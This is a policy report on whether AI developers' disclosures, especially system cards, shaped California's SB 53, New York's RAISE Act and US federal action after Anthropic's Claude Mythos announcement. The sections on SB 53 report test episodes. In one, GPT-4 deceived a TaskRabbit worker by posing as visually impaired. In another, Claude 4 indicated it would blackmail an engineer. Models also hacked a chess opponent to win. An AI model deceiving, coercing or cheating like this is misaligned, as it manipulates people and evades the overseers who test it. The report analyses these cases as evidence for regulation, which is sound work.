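# Do developer disclosures such as system cards ever change the rules?

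## What are these disclosures, and what would count as one changing a rule?

Developer disclosures are documents in which technology companies describe the AI systems and online services they build or run. They cover what a system is for, how it performed in tests, what risks the company found and what it did about them. Companies publish some of these documents by choice and others because laws in Europe and the United States require it. Engineers, customers and researchers use them. Officials who write rules for the technology could use them too, but it is much less clear whether they do, and whether any rule is different because of them.

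Four kinds of document matter most: the model card, the system card, the data protection impact assessment and the transparency report.

### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It is a record of one or two pages that anyone releasing a trained machine learning model would attach to it. The card has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors likely to affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The researchers mainly wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups, because a model that performs well on average can still fail badly on, for example, darker-skinned women. They named policymakers among the expected readers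 and thought a card could help regulators work out what to ask about a model. But they could not require anyone to write one, and they said a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

Developers adopted model cards unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that by October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models, had cards. Those models drew about 90% of all downloads, so the gap was smaller than the raw count suggests. The cards' contents are more worrying. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations, which a regulator would presumably read first. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards had a limitations section. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a later set of cards, in which almost all gave intended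 uses, fewer discussed limitations, and none discussed trade-offs such as accuracy against fairness.

Meta introduced the system card in February 2022. A product such as a social media feed combines several models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and a card for each model leaves out how they work together. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed a document covering a system's components, their interactions and the data they use. The pilot in Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed, in terms meant for both experts and ordinary users.

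The name has since come to mean something rather different. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 as an account of the model's capabilities and limits, safety tests before and after release, and evaluations by outside groups. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 covered attempts to break the model's safeguards and the risks of letting it operate a computer. Microsoft publishes much the same material under the name "Transparency Notes", and Google puts some of it in model cards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often use "model card" and "system card" for the same sort of report. From here on, "model card" means the short document, and "system card" means the longer report on safety tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a release.

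Both began as voluntary documents, so developers decide what goes in them. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, compares several. Meta's card for its first LLaMA language model broke the training data down by source, but the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and how its training data was constructed. The NTIA observed that outsiders comparing such documents have trouble telling whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

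### Data protection impact assessments

European and UK law require an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. This applies to AI developers whenever their plans for personal data meet that test. Few people outside the organisation ever see the DPIA.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains data protection impact assessments in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The organisation doing the assessment describes how it will process the data, assesses whether the processing is necessary and appropriate, and identifies and reduces the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has fields for the organisations involved, the data, the purposes (including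 secondary uses), and the means of processing, but organisations may use another format.

Organisations have no general duty to publish their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks only that they consider doing so, with sensitive details removed. The regulator receives a copy if it asks for one, or if the organisation must consult it before processing data because a high risk remains that the organisation cannot reduce. An organisation that judges its own safeguards sufficient can therefore keep its DPIA private unless the regulator asks for it.

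### Two things called a transparency report

For more than a decade, "transparency report" has meant a report that an internet company publishes, usually once or twice a year, with counts of government demands for user data and often of the content it took down. Far more companies began publishing them after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance, and the EU now requires large platforms to do so. Their value is disputed, and the NTIA cites legal scholar Evelyn Douek's discussion of them as "transparency theater".

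California has since given the name "transparency report" to a document that describes a single AI model, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. This report uses "model transparency report" for that document and "platform transparency report" for the older kind, which gives statistics on a company's conduct over some months.

| Document | Author | Contents | Voluntary? | Who receives it |
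|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model's developer | Intended uses, test results, limits | Yes | The public |
| System card | Developer of the deployed system | Safety tests, risks found, safeguards | Originally; it can now serve as California's model transparency report | The public |
| DPIA | Organisation that processes personal data | The processing, its necessity, risks and measures against them | No, if the processing is high-risk | Often nobody outside; the authority on request or in prior consultation |
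| Platform transparency report | Online platform | Removals, complaints, user numbers, government requests | Originally; the EU requires it of large platforms | The public |
| Model transparency report | Developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models | An account of the model at release | No, in California | The public |

### Rules, routing and regulatory learning

In this report, a rule is a statute, regulation, executive order, official guidance or binding code. Changes to products or contracts do not count as rule changes.

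In a case from Luxembourg, a bank decided to adjust its customer chatbot after a test, but no rule changed. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot for bias with more than a hundred challenges in three languages. They found no overt discrimination, but its safety filters refused some requests tied to particular communities and allowed equivalent requests tied to others. Customers may well be better off for the adjustment. The finding had no set path to an authority, however, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, reserves formal reporting for matters such as serious incidents.

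A routing mechanism is an arrangement that delivers a disclosure to an authority and obliges someone there to act on it. Posting a document on a public web page creates no such obligation. The AI Act contains a modest example of a routing mechanism in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which let a company develop and test a system under a national authority's supervision. The authority writes an exit report on each test. Under the AI Act's *Article 57*, if the company agrees, the European Commission and the board of national representatives may read these reports and must then take them into account "as appropriate", which is a weak duty to act.

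Routing is supposed to produce regulatory learning, in which an authority revises its rules in light of evidence about how systems and the existing rules work. Article 57 of the AI Act lists "contributing to evidence-based regulatory learning" among the objectives of sandboxes, and Recital 139 connects such learning to "future adaptions of the legal framework". In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) go further and treat the whole Act as, in the first instance, a framework for finding out which measures work, because they consider methods for assessing AI risk still immature.

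Buscemi and colleagues use "regulatory learning" more broadly, to include an engineer discovering a gap in a testing method, but the narrower sense is the one that bears on rules. They also warn that experiments do not automatically lead to better rules. They cite Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found little evidence that benefits to participating firms improved the wider regulatory system. The conditions they list include comparable reporting, keeping negative results, and an institutional process for turning findings into guidance or revised rules. Most of Europe's AI sandboxes cannot yet be judged this way, because the EU has moved the deadline for setting them up to August 2027.

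### Five steps from a document to a changed rule

For a disclosure to change a rule, five things have to happen. The company publishes the document or files it. The document reaches an official with some hand in making rules. The official, or someone on the official's staff, reads it. An official document cites it. Finally, the text of a rule comes out differently because of it. (An official can skip the fourth step and use a document without citing it, which makes the influence harder to detect.)

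A dated copy or a filing receipt makes it easy to check that a disclosure was published. The relevant version is the one that existed while officials were working on the rule, but it can be hard to identify. Developers often don't update documentation when the model changes, and many don't number versions consistently, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025).

Showing that a disclosure reached rule-makers takes more than a link on a company's website. The evidence could be a submission to a public consultation, a covering letter, or a committee record of a witness handing the document over. A legal duty to file the disclosure with rule-makers would also settle the question. Without that duty, whether the information reaches them depends largely on luck, because details about a single model may be scattered across white papers, code repositories and blog posts.

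Reading leaves the fewest traces. A legislator may repeat a figure from a system card at a hearing, a regulator may write back with questions, or a freedom-of-information request may turn up staff notes. There is some reason to doubt that officials read the cards often. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, argue that the cards are close to inscrutable for lay readers, citing Meta's description of Llama 3.1 as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They want the US standards institute, NIST, to design a plain-language version for policymakers. Legislators have staff who can help with jargon, though, so it can't be the only obstacle. In a more troubling example from the same paper, a researcher in 2023 found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions. The card for a popular model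 trained on LAION data warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" but did not mention the finding, so even an official who read the whole card would not have learned of it there.

Citations are easier to find, in footnotes, recitals, legislative findings and committee reports. The NTIA's footnotes, for example, cite the cards for Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA models. But the agency cited them as examples of uneven documentation, so it was learning about disclosure and hardly at all about the models' hazards. Its findings also appeared in a policy report, which is not legally binding.

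The last step calls for a comparison of texts, and for some ground for attributing the difference between them to the disclosure.

### Citation and cause

An official who has already decided on a rule still has to justify it, and a company's own admission of a risk is good evidence to cite. In that case, the disclosure supports the decision but didn't influence it. Someone who has only the finished text cannot tell whether a cited disclosure changed the official's mind or was only used to justify the rule.

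The order of events can also mislead, since a rule change that follows a disclosure may have another cause. Buscemi and colleagues describe a pilot test of Covenance, an Italian start-up whose software helps organisations write DPIAs. The participants could not fully put the AI Act's transparency duties into practice because an EU code of practice on AI-generated content was not ready. The code later appeared, and Buscemi and colleagues count this as their learning cycle "completing at the European level". But the Act had already provided for the code, and its drafters would presumably have finished it without the pilot. Buscemi and colleagues do say that their cases do not demonstrate better outcomes, which would take a controlled comparison. In other cases, a single accident may prompt both a company's disclosure and a legislature's bill, or a company may publish because it expects a law.

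A disclosure changed a rule if the rule would read differently had the company published nothing. The best evidence of this is a pair of drafts, one from before the disclosure and one from after, that differ on a point the disclosure raised. The case is stronger if the drafters could not have got the information anywhere else. Their testimony also helps, although people who write laws have reasons to remember the process as better informed than it was.

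Four grades are enough to sort the cases:

1. **No trace.** No available record connects the disclosure with the rule.
2. **Cited as background.** An official document mentions the disclosure to describe the technology or the industry. Strike out the reference and the argument for the rule still stands.
3. **Cited as a reason.** Officials give something in the disclosure as a ground for the rule, or for one of its provisions.
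4. **Text demonstrably altered.** Drafts or other records show that the wording changed because of the disclosure.

Only the fourth grade establishes cause, and its standard is strict. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, and that this experience "enabled" the national AI agency to publish compliance guidelines that December. This is a plausible case of regulatory learning, and "enabled" implies cause, but it would meet the fourth grade only if someone traced a specific passage in the guidelines to something learned from one of the 12 systems.

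The scale is more likely to understate the influence of confidential documents than of public ones. A data protection authority might revise its guidance after reading a dozen DPIAs and cite none of them, to protect the organisations concerned. If a legislature publishes its drafts and bill analyses, and none of them mentions a well-known system card, a "no trace" verdict is fairly good evidence that the card did not matter. The same verdict on a DPIA in a regulator's files is weak evidence that the DPIA did not matter.

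## Did system cards help to produce the frontier AI laws of California and New York?

California and New York each enacted a law on frontier models in 2025, and system cards appeared in the official case for both laws. We can trace the companies' disclosures through at least part of the legislative process using the drafts, committee analyses and press releases from those months.

### A veto that asked for evidence

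In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the safety of frontier models. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

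Newsom was still open to regulation, and wrote in his veto message that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state. Their working group posted a draft online in March 2025 and published the final version that June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

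This is a nearly ideal case for testing whether disclosures matter. A governor had written that he wanted evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and over the next nine months the companies best placed to know published some.

### What the companies disclosed

Section 1.4 of the California report covers what had changed since the veto. It starts with technical progress, such as models that reason through a problem in many steps, and then turns to danger. Most of the evidence on danger comes from five documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote about their own products.

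In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in late February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic then required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May, in the card for its next major model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that it had turned on these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues also cite this card as evidence that the model could help users get biological knowledge that has dangerous uses and find sources of nuclear-grade uranium.

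OpenAI's contribution began with deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In late February the company rated its risk "Medium" in three areas: weapons of the kinds just listed, cybersecurity, and the ability to operate without human oversight. It also wrote that its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and repeated the statement in April in the card for its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that could give such help would exceed OpenAI's threshold for high risk, and the company expected its models to reach that level soon.

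Google's document, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, concerned cyberattacks. Google defines a "critical capability level" at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level, but it had passed an early warning threshold, and Google thought revised versions might reach the level over the next few months.

All five documents describe how close a model had come to a threshold the company had set for itself. This limits what an outsider can conclude from them, since another company might have set the threshold elsewhere or tested differently. But the documents suited Newsom's request for a trajectory, because each company was forecasting what its own next models might do, using information that nobody outside had. Outsiders could test a model once it was public, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which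 o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But outsiders could hardly have known that Anthropic expected its next model to need stronger safeguards.

From all this, the working group drew the general conclusion that companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". It did not derive a specific duty or threshold from any individual card. It came closest in the chapter on which developers a law should cover, where it suggested that the risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks might be a basis for consensus.

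### What changed between the March draft and the June report

If system cards influenced the working group's advice, that advice should have changed after they were published. Bommasani and colleagues list their revisions in section 6.4 and attribute them to further review, outside feedback and the speed of change in the field. They added "multiple paragraphs which discuss new empirical evidence for frontier AI risks" to the introduction. They also write that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even since March.

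Some of the evidence cited for this predates the draft, since the cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deep research date from late February. The o3 and o4-mini card and the Claude Opus 4 card came after the draft. Google's presumably did too, because in March the report still named Gemini 2.0 as Google's leading model. The newer material may have come from ordinary public comment. The group received more than 60 submissions, and several people told it that new evidence had appeared since the draft.

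The rest of the list is weaker evidence that the cards had an influence. Commenters on the March draft criticised its chapters on transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds, including its treatment of whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The working group had therefore chosen its main subjects before OpenAI published the April card or Anthropic the May one. The June changes to those chapters are mostly refinements and do not seem to be reactions to a biology test. For example, the group acknowledged that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment, and it sharpened its criticism of thresholds that rely only on computing power.

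One revision might be an exception. Bommasani and colleagues rewrote part of their second chapter to account for models that companies use internally. In that chapter they warn that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", and legislative staff later quoted the passage in support of a duty to send the state summaries of internal risk assessments. If a system card prompted the revision, it may have contributed to that statutory duty. But they don't explain why they made the change, and when they discuss deceptive models in their introduction, they cite other research and none of the five cards.

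Some commenters on the draft saw system cards as a sign that AI companies were behaving well, whereas the working group had treated them as evidence of danger. The draft had compared AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, whose producers hid what they knew. These commenters replied that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco companies ever were, because they publish system cards and safety reports voluntarily. The final report keeps the comparison but disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share those industries' motives.

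### From the report into SB 53

Wiener's second attempt at a law was SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, dates the proposal to 7 January 2025, before any of the five cards was published. But the early bill was probably rather different from the final law. In July its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster), which does not mention the disclosure duties at the centre of the final law.

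Wiener said the requirement to publish safety protocols was drawn from the working group's recommendations. His statement appears in the staff analysis for a July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). This is good evidence that the report shaped the bill, but much weaker evidence that system cards did, because the recommendations were older than most of the cards.

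The statement also contains a clue about which evidence carried weight. Wiener credits the report with showing growing evidence of severe risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Those words come from an earlier passage, not from the section on system cards. In that passage, Bommasani and colleagues summarise the *International AI Safety Report*, a January 2025 assessment by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The passage has the evidence for these risks as "unclear but growing", and Wiener dropped the "unclear". The same three dangers reappear in nearly the same words in finding (j) of the statute.

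Committee staff did cite system cards directly in their September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). In a paragraph on loss of control, they described a test from the GPT-4 card in which the model tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. They called a test from the Claude 4 card, in which the model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer, "even more troubling".

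These are background citations. The same paragraph describes other experiments, including one in which models cheated at chess by hacking the opposing program, and it would make its point without the two cards. More surprisingly, on biological weapons, the subject on which the companies had disclosed most, staff mentioned neither OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement nor Anthropic's decision to switch on ASL-3, although the working group had reported both only three months earlier. Staff relied instead on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens.

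The enacted law opens with a list of findings, many of which paraphrase the working group's principles. In finding (o), the Legislature cites the governor's report and testimony at hearings as reflecting "advances in AI model capabilities that could pose potential catastrophic risk". The report's evidence about recent dangerous advances consists largely of the companies' cards. The contents of the cards are therefore probably an indirect reason for the law, though the Legislature names no card, company or test result.

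### The system card becomes a legal form

The existence of system cards had a more direct effect on SB 53 than anything the companies wrote in them. In the committee's September analysis, staff observed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth depending on the developer", which could make some models look safer than others when they are not. In finding (l), the Legislature similarly notes that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or fully enough. It concludes that reporting should be mandatory and standardised.

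In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic pointed to its own system cards and safety policy, and wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, companies might have growing incentives to disclose less in order to compete. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had an interest in making it, since a law of this kind adds little work for a company that already publishes such documents and requires its rivals to do the same.

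The bill then changed to let developers use the cards, which companies had invented for their own purposes, to meet a legal duty. The July analysis describes the model transparency report but does not mention using an existing document for it. By September the bill had a new clause, which remains in the law, saying that a developer complies if it puts the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card".

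The cards may also have influenced a phrase elsewhere in the law. The critical safety incidents that developers must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception would probably cover the TaskRabbit and blackmail episodes, which both took place in tests. Whoever drafted it seems to have had tests like these in mind. But outside researchers had published similar experiments, so crediting the phrase to a card would require some record of the drafting.

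### How opponents narrowed the bill

The July hearing made SB 53 stronger in several respects. Committee amendments added yearly outside audits from 2030, for example, on the working group's advice. In September the bill shrank again. The Assembly committee gives the reason plainly, which is that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were these:

| Subject | Before the September amendments | After them |
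|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology, by advice to the Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
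| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change in the table made the law broader. Several of the others went against the working group, which had favoured independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a company's size. The June revisions to its report had also raised the case for protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, cited the report's warning about size thresholds to argue that the bill wrongly exempted small developers, and its advice on handling security flaws to argue against disclosing too much.

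These amendments are by far the clearest case of cause and effect in the history of SB 53. In its papers, the committee gives the earlier and later text and attributes the changes to opposition to the bill. There is no comparable evidence that any finding in a system card changed the bill.

California's proposed law also became weaker as developers' disclosures became more alarming, which counts against the idea that such disclosures produce strict rules. Between the veto and September 2025, Anthropic went from expecting to need ASL-3 to activating it, and OpenAI twice warned that its models were close to helping novices with biological weapons. Over the same period, the proposed law lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, its state board and its audits. Without the system cards, the law might have been weaker still, or Newsom might have vetoed it again. But the lighter burden on companies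 is a more obvious explanation for his change of mind. The law he signed on 29 September 2025 didn't resolve his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, since it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### New York and "on the cusp"

In New York, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report. In a release that day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) argued for the bill by saying OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. The release linked the words "on the cusp" to the o3 and o4-mini system card.

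In one respect this is better evidence than any for California's law, because it shows that someone in the office of a bill's sponsor had found a relevant passage in a system card and that the senator used it in public as a reason for the law. The release also links to the *International AI Safety Report*, a newspaper article, an OpenAI report on misuse of its models and a Microsoft post about a cybercrime network, so most of its supporting evidence came from AI companies. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, an explainer for a technology audience, repeats the system card quotation to show why supporters thought the bill urgent.

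The card came out too late to explain the bill, though. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the proposal to 5 March, the month before OpenAI published the card. The first text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, already covered biological weapons. It also required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

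OpenAI had first used the "on the cusp" wording in the deep research card in late February, about a week before Bores's bill appeared. That card could have influenced the bill, but a week is very little time to conceive and draft one, and California's vetoed SB 1047 is a more likely source. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes RAISE as inspired by SB 1047. The first text of RAISE supports this, since it defines a frontier model by the same two figures as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

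A card could still have affected the later drafts. Open States (2025), a service that tracks state legislation, records amendments in the Senate on 3 and 9 June, after the April card and just before the vote. One difference between the March text and the version that passed is that the penalties changed from a percentage of a developer's training costs to fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A biology test seems unlikely to have influenced that change.

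After June the sponsors relied on the card less. Their statement of 31 July, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), drew instead on a spoken warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us," the sponsors wrote. His remark was perhaps easier to use than a technical document, and it made much the same point. When the governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill in December, the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), cited the *International AI Safety Report* and quoted no system card.

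By then California's law had become the more important influence. Gounardes and Bores had already used it to press Hochul to act, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, whose full title includes "California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible". A follow-up bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeals the text that had passed in June and substitutes wording very close to SB 53. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models. It also repeats, almost word for word, California's finding about voluntary frameworks and inconsistent disclosure, and the clause that lets a system card serve as the required report. New York kept some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline, but the system card entered its text because legislators copied California.

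### Rival explanations

Anyone who credits the cards with these laws has to explain what they added to several other causes.

One cause of the state laws was the absence of federal law. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". Anthropic told the Assembly committee that AI would keep advancing without a consensus in Washington, and Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that states must act until Congress does. In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, criticized the plan as "a 10-year regulatory vacuum" and offered RAISE as the sensible alternative. Congress dropped the moratorium that summer. If it had passed, it would have put both state laws at serious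 risk, regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic had published.

Lobbying explains much of what the laws leave out. In New York, the sponsors accused technology companies and investors of spending millions to kill or weaken RAISE. The sponsors were not neutral, but the opposition is easy to confirm. The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected to regulating models before deployment. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, warned that the bill would undermine New York as a centre of AI innovation. The follow-up bill drops the ban on deployment, though its resemblance to SB 53 suggests that legislators also wanted to match California.

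The *International AI Safety Report* is the most serious rival to system cards as an influence on the laws, because it also gave legislators an authoritative statement that frontier models might be dangerous. It was easier to cite than the cards, since it came from a large international panel rather than a company. Its list of dangers appears in Wiener's statement, in California's findings and in the New York sponsors' releases from the vote to the signing. The cards had newer and more specific information, but legislators seem to have had little need for specifics, since neither law sets a limit that depends on how a model performed in a biology test.

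If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published no cards in 2025, Newsom's working group would still have existed, and its March draft would have recommended much the same things. Wiener and Bores would still have had their bills, and the international report would still have supplied the list of risks. But the working group would have lost most of its case that the danger was growing quickly. That might have mattered to Newsom, who had asked for exactly that kind of evidence. The cards may have made it easier for him to sign, but a narrow bill with the support of a leading developer was already much easier to sign than SB 1047.

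If companies had never published system cards or safety frameworks, the outcome would have differed more. Legislators would have had no working example of the disclosure they wanted to require, and Anthropic could not have told them that the bill merely formalised existing practice. But the law would not necessarily have been weaker. The companies' silence would have made the comparison with tobacco more convincing, and legislators might have insisted on audits. Voluntary disclosure may have made a law both easier to pass and milder.

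### Grading the two cases

In California, the companies' disclosures about danger barely reach the third grade, "cited as a reason". The committee's references to the GPT-4 and Claude 4 cards are background, which is the second grade. The case for the third grade depends on finding (o), where the Legislature relies on a report that relies on the cards. No change to the drafts of SB 53 can be traced to a test result.

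The clause on system cards meets the fourth grade, "text demonstrably altered". It appeared in the September bill but not the July one, and nobody would have written it if companies had not been publishing system cards. The effect is small, though, because the clause settles which document a developer may use and has nothing to do with what any card disclosed.

New York's case is also third grade, based on Gounardes's release. He cited a specific finding from a system card as a reason for the law, which is more than the California Legislature did. But he did so on the day the bill passed, three months after Bores had introduced a text that already dealt with biological weapons. The card helped him defend the bill, but there is no sign that it changed what the bill required.

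## Did Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos change US federal policy?

The California and New York bills were older than most of the system cards that their supporters later cited, but at the federal level the disclosure came first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, largely because the model was too good at hacking. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on how the government should examine such models.

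Until then the Trump administration had been moving the other way. President Biden had ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explains his later change of course in one word, "Mythos". This makes it the most promising case so far of a disclosure that changed a federal rule. But Anthropic described the model in public documents, briefed officials privately and let some government bodies test it, so it is hard to tell which disclosure mattered.

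### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic published three documents about the model that day. The longest, the *System Card* (2026), has more than 240 pages. It reports that Mythos Preview could find "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases the model could also write a working attack that used them, with very little human direction.

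The test results behind this vary in value. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic gave it from a public hacking benchmark, on every attempt, which mostly shows that the benchmark had become too easy. A test on the Firefox browser was more informative. Anthropic gave the model 50 types of crash in a version of Firefox whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed, removed some of the browser's defences, and told the model to build an attack that would run its own code. In earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

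Anthropic also disclosed limits to the model's abilities. In outside tests, the model could break into small, poorly defended company networks from start to finish, but it failed on a simulation of industrial systems and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs safely.

The second document, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was shorter and easier to quote. It announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also announced that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and others would use the model to fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The third document, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity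 capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gave technical details of flaws that developers had already fixed.

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model and reported them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*,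 which relies on public evidence, also finds a major advance in exploiting known flaws, but says the practical gain in discovering flaws is less clear.

### From private briefing to executive order

Officials knew about Mythos before the public did. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's uses for attack and defence before it launched Glasswing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The agencies briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body (Defense One, 2026).

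The first visible reaction came on launch day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two men "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers were aware of them.

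On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The meeting was awkward because the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its software for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos, but that one administration official complained Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

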